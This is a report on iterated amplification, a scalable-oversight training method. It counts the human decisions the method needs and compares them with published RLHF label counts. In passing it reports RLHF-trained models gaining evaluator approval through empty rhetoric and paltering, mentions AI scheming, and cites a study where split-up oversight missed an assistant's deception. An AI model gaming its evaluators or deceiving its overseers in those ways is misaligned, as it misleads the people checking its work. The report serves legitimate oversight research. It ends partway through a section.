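# How many human judgments iterated amplification needs, and how to reduce them

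## What iterated amplification asks of its human overseer

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for any human to answer or check alone. A human answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model. The model then learns to give the same answer without the human, and copies of the improved model help the human with harder questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method and tried it on small algorithmic problems. It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of training AI systems well with limited human supervision.

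The human stays inside the training process, so training needs human judgments for as long as it runs. Nobody has published how many judgments a full-scale run takes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production as of October 2026.

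### Labels, and where they stop working

To train a model on a task, developers need a training signal, which is some way of telling how well the model is doing. In Go, a program can supply the signal by using the rules to work out who won. Most useful tasks have no such program, so people supply the signal by doing the task themselves or by judging the model's attempts.

The best-known way of using such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect labels and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how the overseer would score a new response. A label is one judgment of a model output, usually a choice between two responses to the same prompt. Third, they train the language model to produce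 responses that the reward model scores highly. People read only the responses they label, and the reward model scores the rest. Lambert calls its score at best a proxy for the real objective.

A model can score better on a proxy without doing better on its target. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

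The difficulty is worse where the human cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. No single person can take in enough about routes, riders, construction and debt to say reliably which design is better, so a model that imitates people's judgments will learn to reproduce their guesses. Waiting to see how each design performs would settle the question, but each data point about the long-term health of a transit system takes ten years to collect.

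Buying more labels does not help either, because averaging over many labellers removes their random errors but not the mistakes they share. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They also say that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

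In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable unaided people are at tasks related to AI oversight, such as spotting unsafe plans or deception by a model. They had 416 raters judge 3,957 items. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, so these figures do not describe oversight in general. But the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the items, which is more than a third of Sonnet's errors. So on hard material, human judgment is an unreliable standard of correctness, but it still contains information that the model lacks.

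### One question, decision by decision

Iterated amplification still needs a human overseer, but the overseer does not have to judge the whole task. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a human can split a piece of a task into clear smaller components and can do very small instances of the task directly. For example, nobody can judge the whole defence of a large computer network, but an expert can split the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction between them, and can tell whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

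Write H for the human overseer and X for the current model. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the composite system, H working together with several copies of X. Given a question Q, the human asks a first subquestion Q₁, and a copy of the model returns an answer A₁. The human reads it, asks Q₂, and so on up to a fixed number k of subquestions, then gives a final answer A. The record of all this is a transcript:

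(Q, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

A human decision is one act by the overseer in such a transcript, either asking a subquestion or giving the final answer. We will count these decisions to measure how much human work amplification requires.

Take the transit question with k = 3, using the subquestions that Christiano and colleagues suggest.

| Entry | Who supplies it | Content | Human decision? |
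|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | Human | Which design is more useful? | Yes |
| A₁ | Copy of the model | A comparison of usefulness | No |
| Q₂ | Human | Which design costs less in total? | Yes |
| A₂ | Copy of the model | A comparison of costs | No |
| Q₃ | Human | What risks or problems does each design have? | Yes |
| A₃ | Copy of the model | A list of risks | No |
| A | Human | The better design, all things considered | Yes |

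The human's four decisions required value judgments but no expert forecast of ridership. To give the final answer, the human must decide how much money a faster commute is worth and which risks a city should accept. Choosing what to ask is also a judgment, because if nobody asks which groups of riders a design serves badly, the answer may never come up.

Iterated amplification needs a human because Christiano and colleagues have no external measure of a good answer to train against. The objective exists only in how the human picks subquestions and combines the replies, and the model has to learn it from those choices while it is also learning to be competent. Reducing the number of human decisions therefore doesn't help if the model can no longer learn the objective from those that remain.

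In this transcript, the copy of the model answers the question about usefulness in one step. The human splits that question into subquestions only when it comes up separately in training, and might then ask about likely usage, capacity at bottlenecks and typical delays. The developers therefore have to choose a set of training questions broad enough to cover both the questions they care about and the subquestions. The human never has to read the whole design document and can look up small parts of it as needed.

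The overseer does not have to split the task well. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than a single copy, the model can still learn from the composite system.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough for the hardest questions. Experts will still disagree on some subquestions that are matters of judgment, but the method assumes that one human can judge each subquestion clearly and correctly. It is also hard to combine subanswers that are uncertain and have correlated errors. In the transit case, the estimates of usage and fare income might both depend on one forecast of population growth, and a human who counted them as two independent reasons would be too confident. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question is still useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. It is an open question how far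 that holds for the research tasks they have in mind.

People may also defer to the subanswers. In one condition of the experiment by Shi and colleagues, Google's Gemini divided each task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rest to the raters. Committee accuracy rose slightly overall, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own. This was not a test of amplification, since Gemini chose the subtasks and, on one dataset, also answered 96% of them. Shi and colleagues also do not claim that the assistance caused the drop. Still, the result suggests that a human can go on making decisions while correcting less and less. How the subanswers are presented also seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people using an AI fact-checking assistant relied on it too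 much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence.

### Distillation, rounds and the tree of humans

The amplified system is slow because every answer takes a person and several runs of the model. Distillation removes the person: developers take only the question and final answer from each transcript and train the model to go straight from one to the other. The trained model doesn't have to reproduce the human's steps internally, and may find a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole.

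A round is one amplification step followed by one distillation step. In the notation of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), system Xₖ (where k numbers the systems) answers the simpler questions, the user combines the replies into an estimate Â, and the next system, Xₖ₊₁, learns to answer the original question with Â as its target. Nothing in the loop compares this estimate with the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues ran the two steps continuously and in parallel, so in their setup a round is whatever stretch of training one chooses to count as one.

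At first the model answers at random, so its subanswers are useless. The human can still answer the easiest questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. The model can then help a little, and the human can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones. The model learns to copy those answers too. Throughout training, the amplified system is modestly better than the model alone, and it improves as the model learns to match it.

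If training succeeded completely, the model would imitate a human who consults copies of the model, each of which imitates a human who consults further copies, and so on. Paul Christiano calls this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it as a massive tree of humans. Training would reach it only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time.

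Running the tree with real people would be impractical. For example, if each human asks three subquestions and the tree extends ten levels below the top, a single question occupies 88,573 people. With a well-trained model, the human at the top makes four decisions and consults three copies of the model, each standing in for a branch of 29,524 people. To train a model that can do this, developers need transcripts at every level of difficulty.

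The substitution lowers accuracy. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the amplified system did slightly worse on questions of a given depth than the model did on questions one level shallower, because each correct answer needs several correct subanswers. Hubinger suggests that some hard problems might need flashes of insight that even the ideal, a tree of people splitting questions, cannot replicate. He adds that only the people who supply the training data need to be able to split the questions, and they can be selected and trained.

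In those experiments, a hand-written program took the human's place and split the questions. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The model learned to solve them almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers. This is decent evidence that the loop can work as a training procedure, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether humans can split real questions well, or whether a model could learn how humans do it.

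### Which cost is at issue

Iterated amplification requires computation and time as well as human judgments. Each training answer uses several runs of the model, which roughly doubled the computation per question in the 2018 experiments. The process takes time because developers cannot collect all the human decisions in advance. A human must read the answer to the first subquestion before choosing the second, and these answers change as the model improves. This report covers only the human judgments.

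The number of human judgments iterated amplification needs affects whether anyone would use it. Hubinger asks whether each proposal is training competitive, meaning that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could do the training without losing that lead. A method that needed a skilled person for each of many millions of decisions would probably not be training competitive.

A thousand RLHF labels and a thousand human decisions in iterated amplification differ in the work they require and the information they provide, because a label covers a whole response while a decision covers one step of an answer. The two methods can also be combined. Christiano and colleagues expect that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model against it, rather than train the model to copy answers. The amplified human would then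 supply something close to labels.

Iterated amplification doesn't require a person to make every decision. Christiano and colleagues already had a second model learn to predict the human's decisions and used it to generate the training answers. Hubinger suggests letting the model replace the human a fixed fraction of the time, or mainly when it is confident. The number of human judgments is therefore partly a design choice. A developer has to decide how many the training needs, and which can be removed without losing what they convey about the objective or missing errors they would have caught.

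## Counting the human decisions in a round

A transcript with k subquestions contains k + 1 human decisions, one for each subquestion and one for the final answer. If the human works through N questions in each round and training lasts T rounds, the whole run takes

human decisions = T × N × (k + 1)

Nobody knows what these quantities would be for a realistic task. Jain and colleagues list iterated amplification among the oversight techniques that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. OpenAI kept people out of its 2018 experiments because including them would have introduced complications. We can still work out what each quantity depends on.

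The developers choose k, the number of subquestions. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, producing one answer took 3 to 10 calls to the model and as many to the stand-in for the human. A larger k allows simpler subquestions but gives the human more answers to read and reconcile.

N depends on how many examples the model needs before it can give the amplified system's answers by itself. N grows as the questions become more varied.

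T depends on how far the hardest questions are from those a person can answer unaided. If distillation worked perfectly, each round after the first would let the model answer questions one level deeper. Real distillation loses some accuracy, so developers will probably need more rounds than levels. They can also trade T against N. More questions per round help the model copy the amplified system more faithfully, while an extra round gives it better answers to copy.

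### What a trained model saves

Suppose people have to answer a question with no model to help them. Each person splits their question into 4 subquestions and passes these to other people, down to five levels below the top. The tree then has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 questions that somebody splits, at 5 decisions each. At the bottom are 4⁵ = 1,024 questions that somebody answers directly, at one decision each. The total is

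341 × 5 + 1,024 = 2,729 decisions

With a trained model answering the subquestions, the same top question takes 5 human decisions. At ten levels, the all-human tree takes about 2.8 million decisions, while the person with the model still makes 5.

The closest measurements with real people come from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise novels in pieces. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each passage, then groups of those summaries, until only one summary is left. Because the program does all the splitting, each task needs only one kind of judgment from a person, who either writes a summary or chooses between two.

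An average book gave about 200 passages and about 20 groups directly above them. Wu and colleagues estimate that a labeller needed 6.5 minutes to read and summarise a passage, so people would need about 22 hours to summarise every passage in one book. A written summary generally took 10 to 15 minutes, so the 20 groups would add three to five hours. A labeller needed just over 13 hours to read and summarise a whole book without splitting it, which is about half as long. Wu and colleagues called building the tree with people "prohibitively expensive". They had the model write the lower summaries, and a labeller could then do a single task anywhere in the tree in less than a fiftieth of the time a whole book took.

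The model's book summaries were still much worse than people's on average, partly because errors accumulated at each level. Wu and colleagues also did not carry out full distillation, since their model had to work through the whole tree again for every new book. But they did show that a trained model can handle the lower levels of a real task and leave a person with a few minutes' work at the top.

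### An example run

The 5 decisions at the top leave out what it cost to train the model. Take a run of 10 rounds with 100,000 human-run questions in each round and k = 4:

10 × 100,000 × 5 = 5,000,000 decisions

At two minutes each, this comes to about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 83 people who each work 2,000 hours. These figures are illustrative. They are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to follow, and no experiment supports them as an estimate. (For comparison, the hand-written program that replaced the human in the 2018 experiments answered at most 24,000 queries on any one task.)

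Whether 5 million decisions is a lot depends on how many questions the model will answer and how deep they are. With an all-human tree, 5 million decisions would answer about 1,800 questions at depth five, but fewer than two at depth ten. A developer with only a few hundred shallow questions would therefore need fewer human decisions by hiring people to answer them than by training a model. At depth ten, training would save decisions by the second question, provided that it works.

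Timings from Wu and colleagues provide a rough check on the figure of two minutes per decision. Their labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage of about 450 words and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Suppose a decision in a transcript also takes 1.5 minutes, and one person reads the question once and then makes all five decisions. The transcript then takes 10 minutes, or two minutes per decision. But thinking of a good subquestion may be more like writing a summary, which took 4 minutes after the reading. In that case, the transcript takes 20 minutes, or 4 minutes per decision.

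It also matters whether the same person stays with the question. Ought, a non-profit that studied whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them up, considered this in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. When other people answer the subquestions, the first person has to wait, and may keep thinking about the problem for much longer than the experiment is meant to allow. Ought preferred to pause the clock and give the next step to a new worker, who sees only the written record. This keeps each contribution short, but every worker has to read the record from the start. Even at 1.5 minutes per decision, a transcript would then take 20 minutes instead of 10. When copies of a model answer the subquestions, the wait is short, so one person could reasonably stay for the whole transcript.

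Ought's experiments allowed more than two minutes. The human worker in its taxonomy has 15 minutes for a short task. Ought (2018) also described an app called Relay, in which people took turns improving shared work under a strict time limit, such as 10 minutes each.

| Change to the example run | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 167,000 |
| 9 subquestions instead of 4 | 10 million | 333,000 |
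| Four minutes per decision | 5 million | 333,000 |
| Three people make every decision separately | 15 million | 500,000 |
| Fifteen minutes per decision | 5 million | 1,250,000 |

The time per decision alone changes the total by a factor of more than seven, so a count of decisions is a poor measure of human effort without a description of what the person has to read and write.

### What the formula leaves out

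Under the formula, every question takes k + 1 decisions, but easy questions need no subquestions. In OpenAI's description, training starts with small tasks that people simply demonstrate, and each demonstration takes one decision. If the whole first round of the example run consisted of such tasks, the total would fall from 5 million decisions to 4.6 million.

Other decisions will need far longer than two minutes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (roughly, pretending to be aligned while pursuing its own goals). Getting this wrong could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment.

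The questions in a round also have to cover the subquestions. The depth-five question above has 1,364 subquestions beneath it, so 100,000 human-run questions would cover only about 73 trees of that size in full. Developers have to sample from the trees and rely on the model to generalise to the rest. Christiano and colleagues chose their training questions so that any subquestion of a training question was reasonably likely to come up in training.

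Wu and colleagues trained one set of models only on the opening section of each book, which meant 10 to 13 passages and the one task that combined them. These models summarised whole books about as well as models trained on tasks from the entire tree. But the tasks in that tree are very similar, because each one is to summarise some text. The subquestions about a transit system range from construction costs to the needs of particular riders, so there is less reason to expect training on one branch to help with another.

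The order of the questions matters too. Wu and colleagues started with the opening passages because later tasks depend on earlier summaries, and they did not want to use human time on tasks with poor inputs. They also found that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. The formula counts a decision based on bad subanswers the same as any other, but the model probably learns less from it.

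Decisions also go out of date as the model changes, because all but the first in each transcript respond to the model's answers. A transcript from the second round shows how the human handled a weak model's answers, which may not be how they would handle better ones in the eighth. Wu and colleagues saw a similar shift, since each round of training changed the summaries that the higher tasks received as input. They did not measure how much harm this did, and they kept training on all their past data. So old decisions probably keep some value, but each round still needs new ones.

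Finally, people make mistakes, so each decision may need more than one person. According to the taxonomy, the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of human calls. If each decision is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five decisions in a transcript are right only 77% of the time. If three people make each decision separately and the majority decides, the figure rises to 96%, but the transcript then needs 15 human judgments instead of five.

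An experiment by Ought (2020) suggests that this is a practical problem. Participants judged whether arguments broken into steps were valid. Judging the steps separately beat chance at telling true claims from false ones, while judging a claim without any breakdown did not. But judgments varied a lot between participants, and the results depended on how Ought pooled them. The experiment therefore gives some support for splitting questions, but also suggests planning for more than one judgment per step.

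The majority rule is less useful for subquestions than for final answers, because three people may ask three different sensible questions, leaving no majority. Somebody then has to choose among them, and the formula does not count that decision. Wu and colleagues used extra human time in another way. They often had a second labeller give detailed feedback and let the first one respond.

Extra judgments also don't help when splitting a task loses what the overseer was supposed to check. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which handing out subtasks helped with factual and reading questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but nobody checked whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Tripling the number of people on each subtask would have tripled the cost without fixing this.

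### Passing a call budget down the tree

With a fixed k, easy and hard questions get the same number of decisions. Ought's taxonomy describes a way to vary this number, using a procedure f(x, n) that solves a task x with at most n calls to a human worker. Each question has a budget of calls. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of the remaining budget it may use, and any unused calls go back into that budget. Ought took the idea from Paul Christiano's code for ALBA, an earlier amplification scheme.

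Suppose a transit question has a budget of 40 calls. The person at the top uses one call herself and allows 15 for comparing the usefulness of the two designs. That comparison takes only 9, so she has 30 left. She allows 10 for the costs, all of which are used, and then has up to 20 for the risks. At 15 minutes a call, the whole question takes at most 10 hours. The full depth-five tree has 1,365 questions, each needing one call, so it would take about 341 hours.

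The cap makes the amount of work predictable, but it does not guarantee a good answer. The person at the top has to guess how hard a subquestion is before anyone has tried it. If she allows too few calls, she gets a poor answer and may not be able to tell that more would have improved it.

Budgets get harder to define if people can go back and revise earlier answers. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, which sketches a practical system, lists "How should budgets work?" as an open question. Ought's best guess was to give each subquestion a small budget at first and increase it later, with unused calls still returning to the parent question, but it was not confident that this was the right option.

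In iterated amplification the model answers the subquestions, so most of them could have a human budget of zero. Budgets would still be useful because a developer could assign human calls to the few branches where the model's answers look weak.

### What the proposers said about training cost

The early proposal for iterated amplification set a target that the finished model should need about the same resources to run as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but it set no target for the resources used in training. Ought's taxonomy was mainly about what amplification could achieve in principle, so it treated reducing the number of human calls as out of scope, although it listed several ways to do it.

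Christiano and colleagues did not estimate human hours. They warned that realistic tasks would probably need many more examples than their toy problems did, since even predicting how a person splits a question might take a high-quality language model. They still expected the amount of human input to be manageable, because splitting a question with the model's help is easier than solving it alone and so should take far fewer examples to learn.

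This is a good reason to think the decisions will be easier to learn than the whole task, but a developer can't use it to work out how many decisions are enough. Each toy problem had one short method for splitting that applied to every instance, while a broad mixture of real questions would need many methods, some of which the human would have to work out on the spot.

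## How the count compares with label counts in RLHF

Several developers have published how many labels they collected for RLHF. The largest count below is about 1.4 million, compared with 5 million decisions in the example run. But one project's label can take many times as much work as another's, so the raw counts are easy to misread.

### Published counts from 2020 to 2023

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers read a post and chose the better of two short summaries. After 64,832 such choices, labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, allowing for differences in length.

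OpenAI then applied the method to a much wider range of requests, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the responses of the smallest resulting model, the smallest version of InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

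For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers asking for help picked the better reply, and workers trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. The last of the four projects, described in *Llama 2* (2023), produced Meta's chat models. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was.

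| Project | Year | Task | Human judgment | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Choice between two summaries | 64,832 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Requests to a general assistant | Written answer | About 13,000 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Requests to a general assistant | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | About 33,000 |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Conversation | Choice between two replies | 166,353 |
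| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Conversation | Written prompt and answer | 27,540 |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Conversation | Choice between two answers | 1,418,091 |

The figure for Bai and colleagues comes from *Llama 2*, which lists 122,387 comparisons for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness. The paper also lists 176,625 comparisons for the Reddit data, nearly three times the number that Stiennon and colleagues give. Stiennon and colleagues also released the judgments they had collected for evaluation, which may explain the difference.

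These older counts are a poor guide to what leading laboratories collect now. Some developers no longer use people to compare responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe how the open models Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 learned from pairs of responses that a judge had scored or ranked automatically. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the developers paired a large model's response with a small model's and assumed that the large model's was better, so the pairs needed no judge. Some recent work still uses human labels indirectly. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) simulated human choices with a Google reward model trained on real human feedback. Their description of the simulator doesn't give the number of labels used to train that model.

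### What one label contains

The InstructGPT label count depends heavily on whether we count rankings or pairwise comparisons. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,000 rankings therefore amount to between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many responses the labellers ranked each time.

Those comparisons carry less information than the same number of separate ones. A ranking of nine responses picks out one of 362,880 possible orders, which is about 18.5 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question). Thirty-six unrelated choices could supply up to 36 bits. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

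Most choices also convey less than one bit about any standard that labellers share. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, one labeller's choice gives only about 0.15 bits about what another would choose. The information is concentrated in the clear cases. When Meta's annotators called one answer significantly better, Meta's safety reward model predicted their choice 94.3% of the time on its own test set. When they called the difference negligible or were unsure, its accuracy was 55.3%, barely better than chance.

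Some developers discard close comparisons, while others keep them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use such data, quotes a rule from Bai and colleagues that keeps a comparison only if the worker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale, so their workers must have made more choices than the training data contains. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with others did not help either.

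A label count can leave out some of the labellers' work as well as some of their choices. Before reading the post, the Reddit labellers wrote down what they thought each of the two summaries meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed afterwards. The researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool so that they could check agreement. Meta's annotators had to write a prompt before comparing responses, and for the safety data they also recorded whether each response was safe.

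Conversely, some of the labels in these projects took the developers no annotation time. Meta trained its reward models on data drawn from 2.9 million comparisons. Its own annotators supplied about half of these, and another million came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Bai and colleagues likewise first trained their reward models on data from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes to indicate preferences. Such votes are useful for a first stage of training, but a developer can't obtain them for a new model's answers to new subquestions.

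Price follows from time. The labellers on the Reddit study and on the book study of Wu and colleagues earned an hourly wage, so the cost of a label is that wage multiplied by the time it takes. Wu and colleagues measured about 1.8 minutes for a choice between two summaries of a passage, when labellers made several choices about the same passage. A written summary, at 6.5 minutes, cost 3.6 times as much. Now suppose that an expert earns five times as much as an ordinary labeller and takes 15 minutes to write a critique. That critique costs as much as 42 ordinary choices. (The wage ratio and the 15 minutes are assumptions to show the scale.)

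In the critique, a labeller can explain what is wrong with a response, which a choice doesn't show, but the developer needs a training method that can use this extra detail. Wu and colleagues had labellers highlight where summaries were inaccurate, incoherent or incomplete, then trained a model on those highlights before turning it into a reward model. The highlights did not improve the reward model, although Wu and colleagues describe the attempt as very exploratory and remained excited about the idea.

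A decision in a transcript falls between these kinds of label. Asking a subquestion is like writing a short demonstration, and a final answer may be a single word or a long piece of writing.

### The book study as a training run

Wu and colleagues' book study is the best available guide to how much labeling is needed when people supervise a task in pieces. They regard it as a specific form of iterated amplification, with two simplifications: a program split the task, and training began at the bottom of the tree.

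The books were mostly fiction and averaged more than 100,000 words. The program produced a tree that usually had four levels.

| Level | What the labeller read | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 450 words of the book | About 100 words |
| First combining level | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 145 words |
| Higher levels | Usually 2 to 8 summaries from the level below | About 290 words |

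At every level, the model learned to imitate summaries written by labellers, and a reward model was trained on labellers' choices between the model's own summaries. Labellers followed the same instructions for writing and comparing. A good summary covered the important information, was accurate, and made sense by itself. At higher levels, it was also supposed to describe larger themes instead of listing events. Labellers judged each summary relative to its length, so that a longer one did not win just by including more. The model and the labellers also saw earlier summaries from the same level, because a passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone.

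Labellers at the higher levels checked each summary only against the summaries below it, not against the book. This accounted for most of the time saved, but it also meant that some errors went unnoticed. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he was asking for her hand in marriage. A labeller one level up would have seen a proposal in the input and had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues wanted labellers to be able to consult the original text, but their models could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and doing so would have complicated the work. In iterated amplification the human can look up small parts of the source, which might catch some of these errors but would add minutes to each decision.

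The project collected about 100,000 written summaries and choices. Wu and colleagues estimated that the same labeller time would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. They doubted that training directly on those summaries would have worked, since the model would have had to learn which of a book's perhaps 100,000 words mattered to each sentence of the summary.

They also tested whether written summaries or choices were the better use of people's time, on the opening passages only. A written summary might contain thousands of bits of information, and a choice contains less than one. Yet a model that learned from 5,000 summaries and 5,000 choices did about as well as one that learned from 10,000 summaries. A model that learned from 10,000 of each did significantly better than one that imitated 20,000 summaries. Based on the timings above, 20,000 summaries take about 2,170 hours,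 while 10,000 summaries and 10,000 choices take about 1,380, roughly a third less.

This result means that bits are no better than raw counts for measuring what a judgment is worth. Most of the information in a written summary concerns wording, and a model that can already write needs little help with that. The same may be true of subquestions. Once a model can propose sensible ones, a person might teach it more per hour by choosing between two proposals than by writing each subquestion from scratch. The book study can't settle this, since its labellers never split a task, and Wu and colleagues found that choosing had an advantage only after the model had reached a certain quality.

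More labels did not always help. Late in the project, Wu and colleagues began sampling tasks from the whole tree by picking a random level and then a random task within it. On average, the few tasks at the top were together sampled as often as the 200 or so passages at the bottom. The last large model they trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it. They had no good explanation, but they suspected poor summaries from the lower levels and noisy choices at the higher ones, and could not rule out a bug.

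OpenAI tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, which it could not have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 5 on just over 15% of its summaries and 6 on just over 5%, a score that OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. The rest mostly contained important events from the book but read like lists. After 100,000 labels, the model matched a person only occasionally, even though the task was unusually uniform and splitting it required no human judgments.

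### The example run beside them

The timings also allow a comparison in hours. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000, each choice took 1.9 minutes or more. For the book study, 100,000 labels would take between 3,000 hours, if all were quick choices about a passage, and 25,000 hours, if all were written summaries at 15 minutes each.

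For the two conversation projects, the table below uses times from the book study. The lower figure is 1.8 minutes, the time for a choice about a passage. The upper figure is 5 minutes, because a set of three choices could take up to 15 minutes. These are rough estimates, particularly for Meta's annotators, who also had to write the prompts. The table omits the InstructGPT rankings because ranking up to nine responses is too different from any task in the book study.

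| Run | Human judgments | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | At least 1.9 | Thousands, as reported |
| Wu and colleagues | About 100,000 | 1.8 to 15 | 3,000 to 25,000 |
| Bai and colleagues | 166,353 | 1.8 to 5, borrowed | 5,000 to 14,000 |
| *Llama 2*, choices only | 1,418,091 | 1.8 to 5, borrowed | 43,000 to 118,000 |
| Example run | 5,000,000 | 2, assumed | 167,000 |

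The example run uses 77 times as many human judgments as the Reddit study and 3.5 times as many as Meta's. It takes 1.4 to 3.9 times as many hours as Meta's, or 2.8 to 7.8 times as many if its decisions take four minutes instead of two.

The example run contains 1 million transcripts, each with five decisions. Its 5 million decisions exceed the number of choices Meta's annotators made, but people would work on only 1 million separate questions, which is fewer than that number. They would spend longer on each question than the annotators spent on each choice.

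A run of this size would probably be expensive but within reach of a large developer. Meta organised human labelling at a comparable scale in 2023, using a process that resembles the rounds of iterated amplification. Its annotators worked in weekly batches, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy when the chat model produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Before training each version, Meta collected new human preferences between the previous version's answers. Bai and colleagues also updated their models roughly once a week with new human data. So developers already know how to keep collecting human judgments as a model changes.

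The comparison is not evidence that 5 million decisions would be enough, or that training needs that many, because the example run's size is an assumption and the RLHF counts mostly reflect where developers stopped. On the Reddit data, doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so each further gain of that size would require doubling the labels again. Meta's reward models were still improving at 1.4 million choices. Its annotators stopped writing answers at 27,540, after the researchers noticed that the model's own answers were often as good and that Meta could put more of the effort into choices.

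The number of labels needed also depends on the training method. In simulations by Asghari and colleagues, a method that kept updating the model and chose its comparisons carefully needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard method that used 200,000. If real people's choices behave like the simulated ones, developers could use label counts that differ more than tenfold and still get models of the same quality.

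The RLHF labellers also judged things they could mostly evaluate, such as short summaries, replies to requests and refusals. The decisions in a transcript are part of answering harder questions. Each decision might still be easier than an RLHF label because it covers a small step, or it might be harder because somebody has to work out what the steps should be. The book study can provide evidence only about the first possibility.

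The comparison also makes the example run look worse than it should, because a person takes part in producing every training answer in that run, which RLHF does not require. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage with no human labels. For most of the book project, a single reinforcement learning run involved up to 150,000 summaries, each scored by the reward model. If people had scored them, even at 1.8 minutes each, a run of that size would have taken 4,500 hours, and every later run would have taken as long. The RLHF counts cover only the judgments people still make when a learned model does most of the judging, while the count of 5 million decisions assumes no such help.

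## Training a model to make the human's decisions

Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, H', to predict what the human would do at each step, so that a person didn't have to work through every transcript. They then used H' in the human's place to produce the training answers. H' plays a role similar to that of a reward model in RLHF.

### The training loop

Four processes run in parallel:

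1. The human answers sampled questions with help from the current model X, and the developers store the transcripts.
2. H' trains on these transcripts, learning to predict each subquestion and each final answer.
3. H' takes the human's place and answers many more questions with help from X. The developers keep only the questions and final answers.
4. X trains on those questions and answers.

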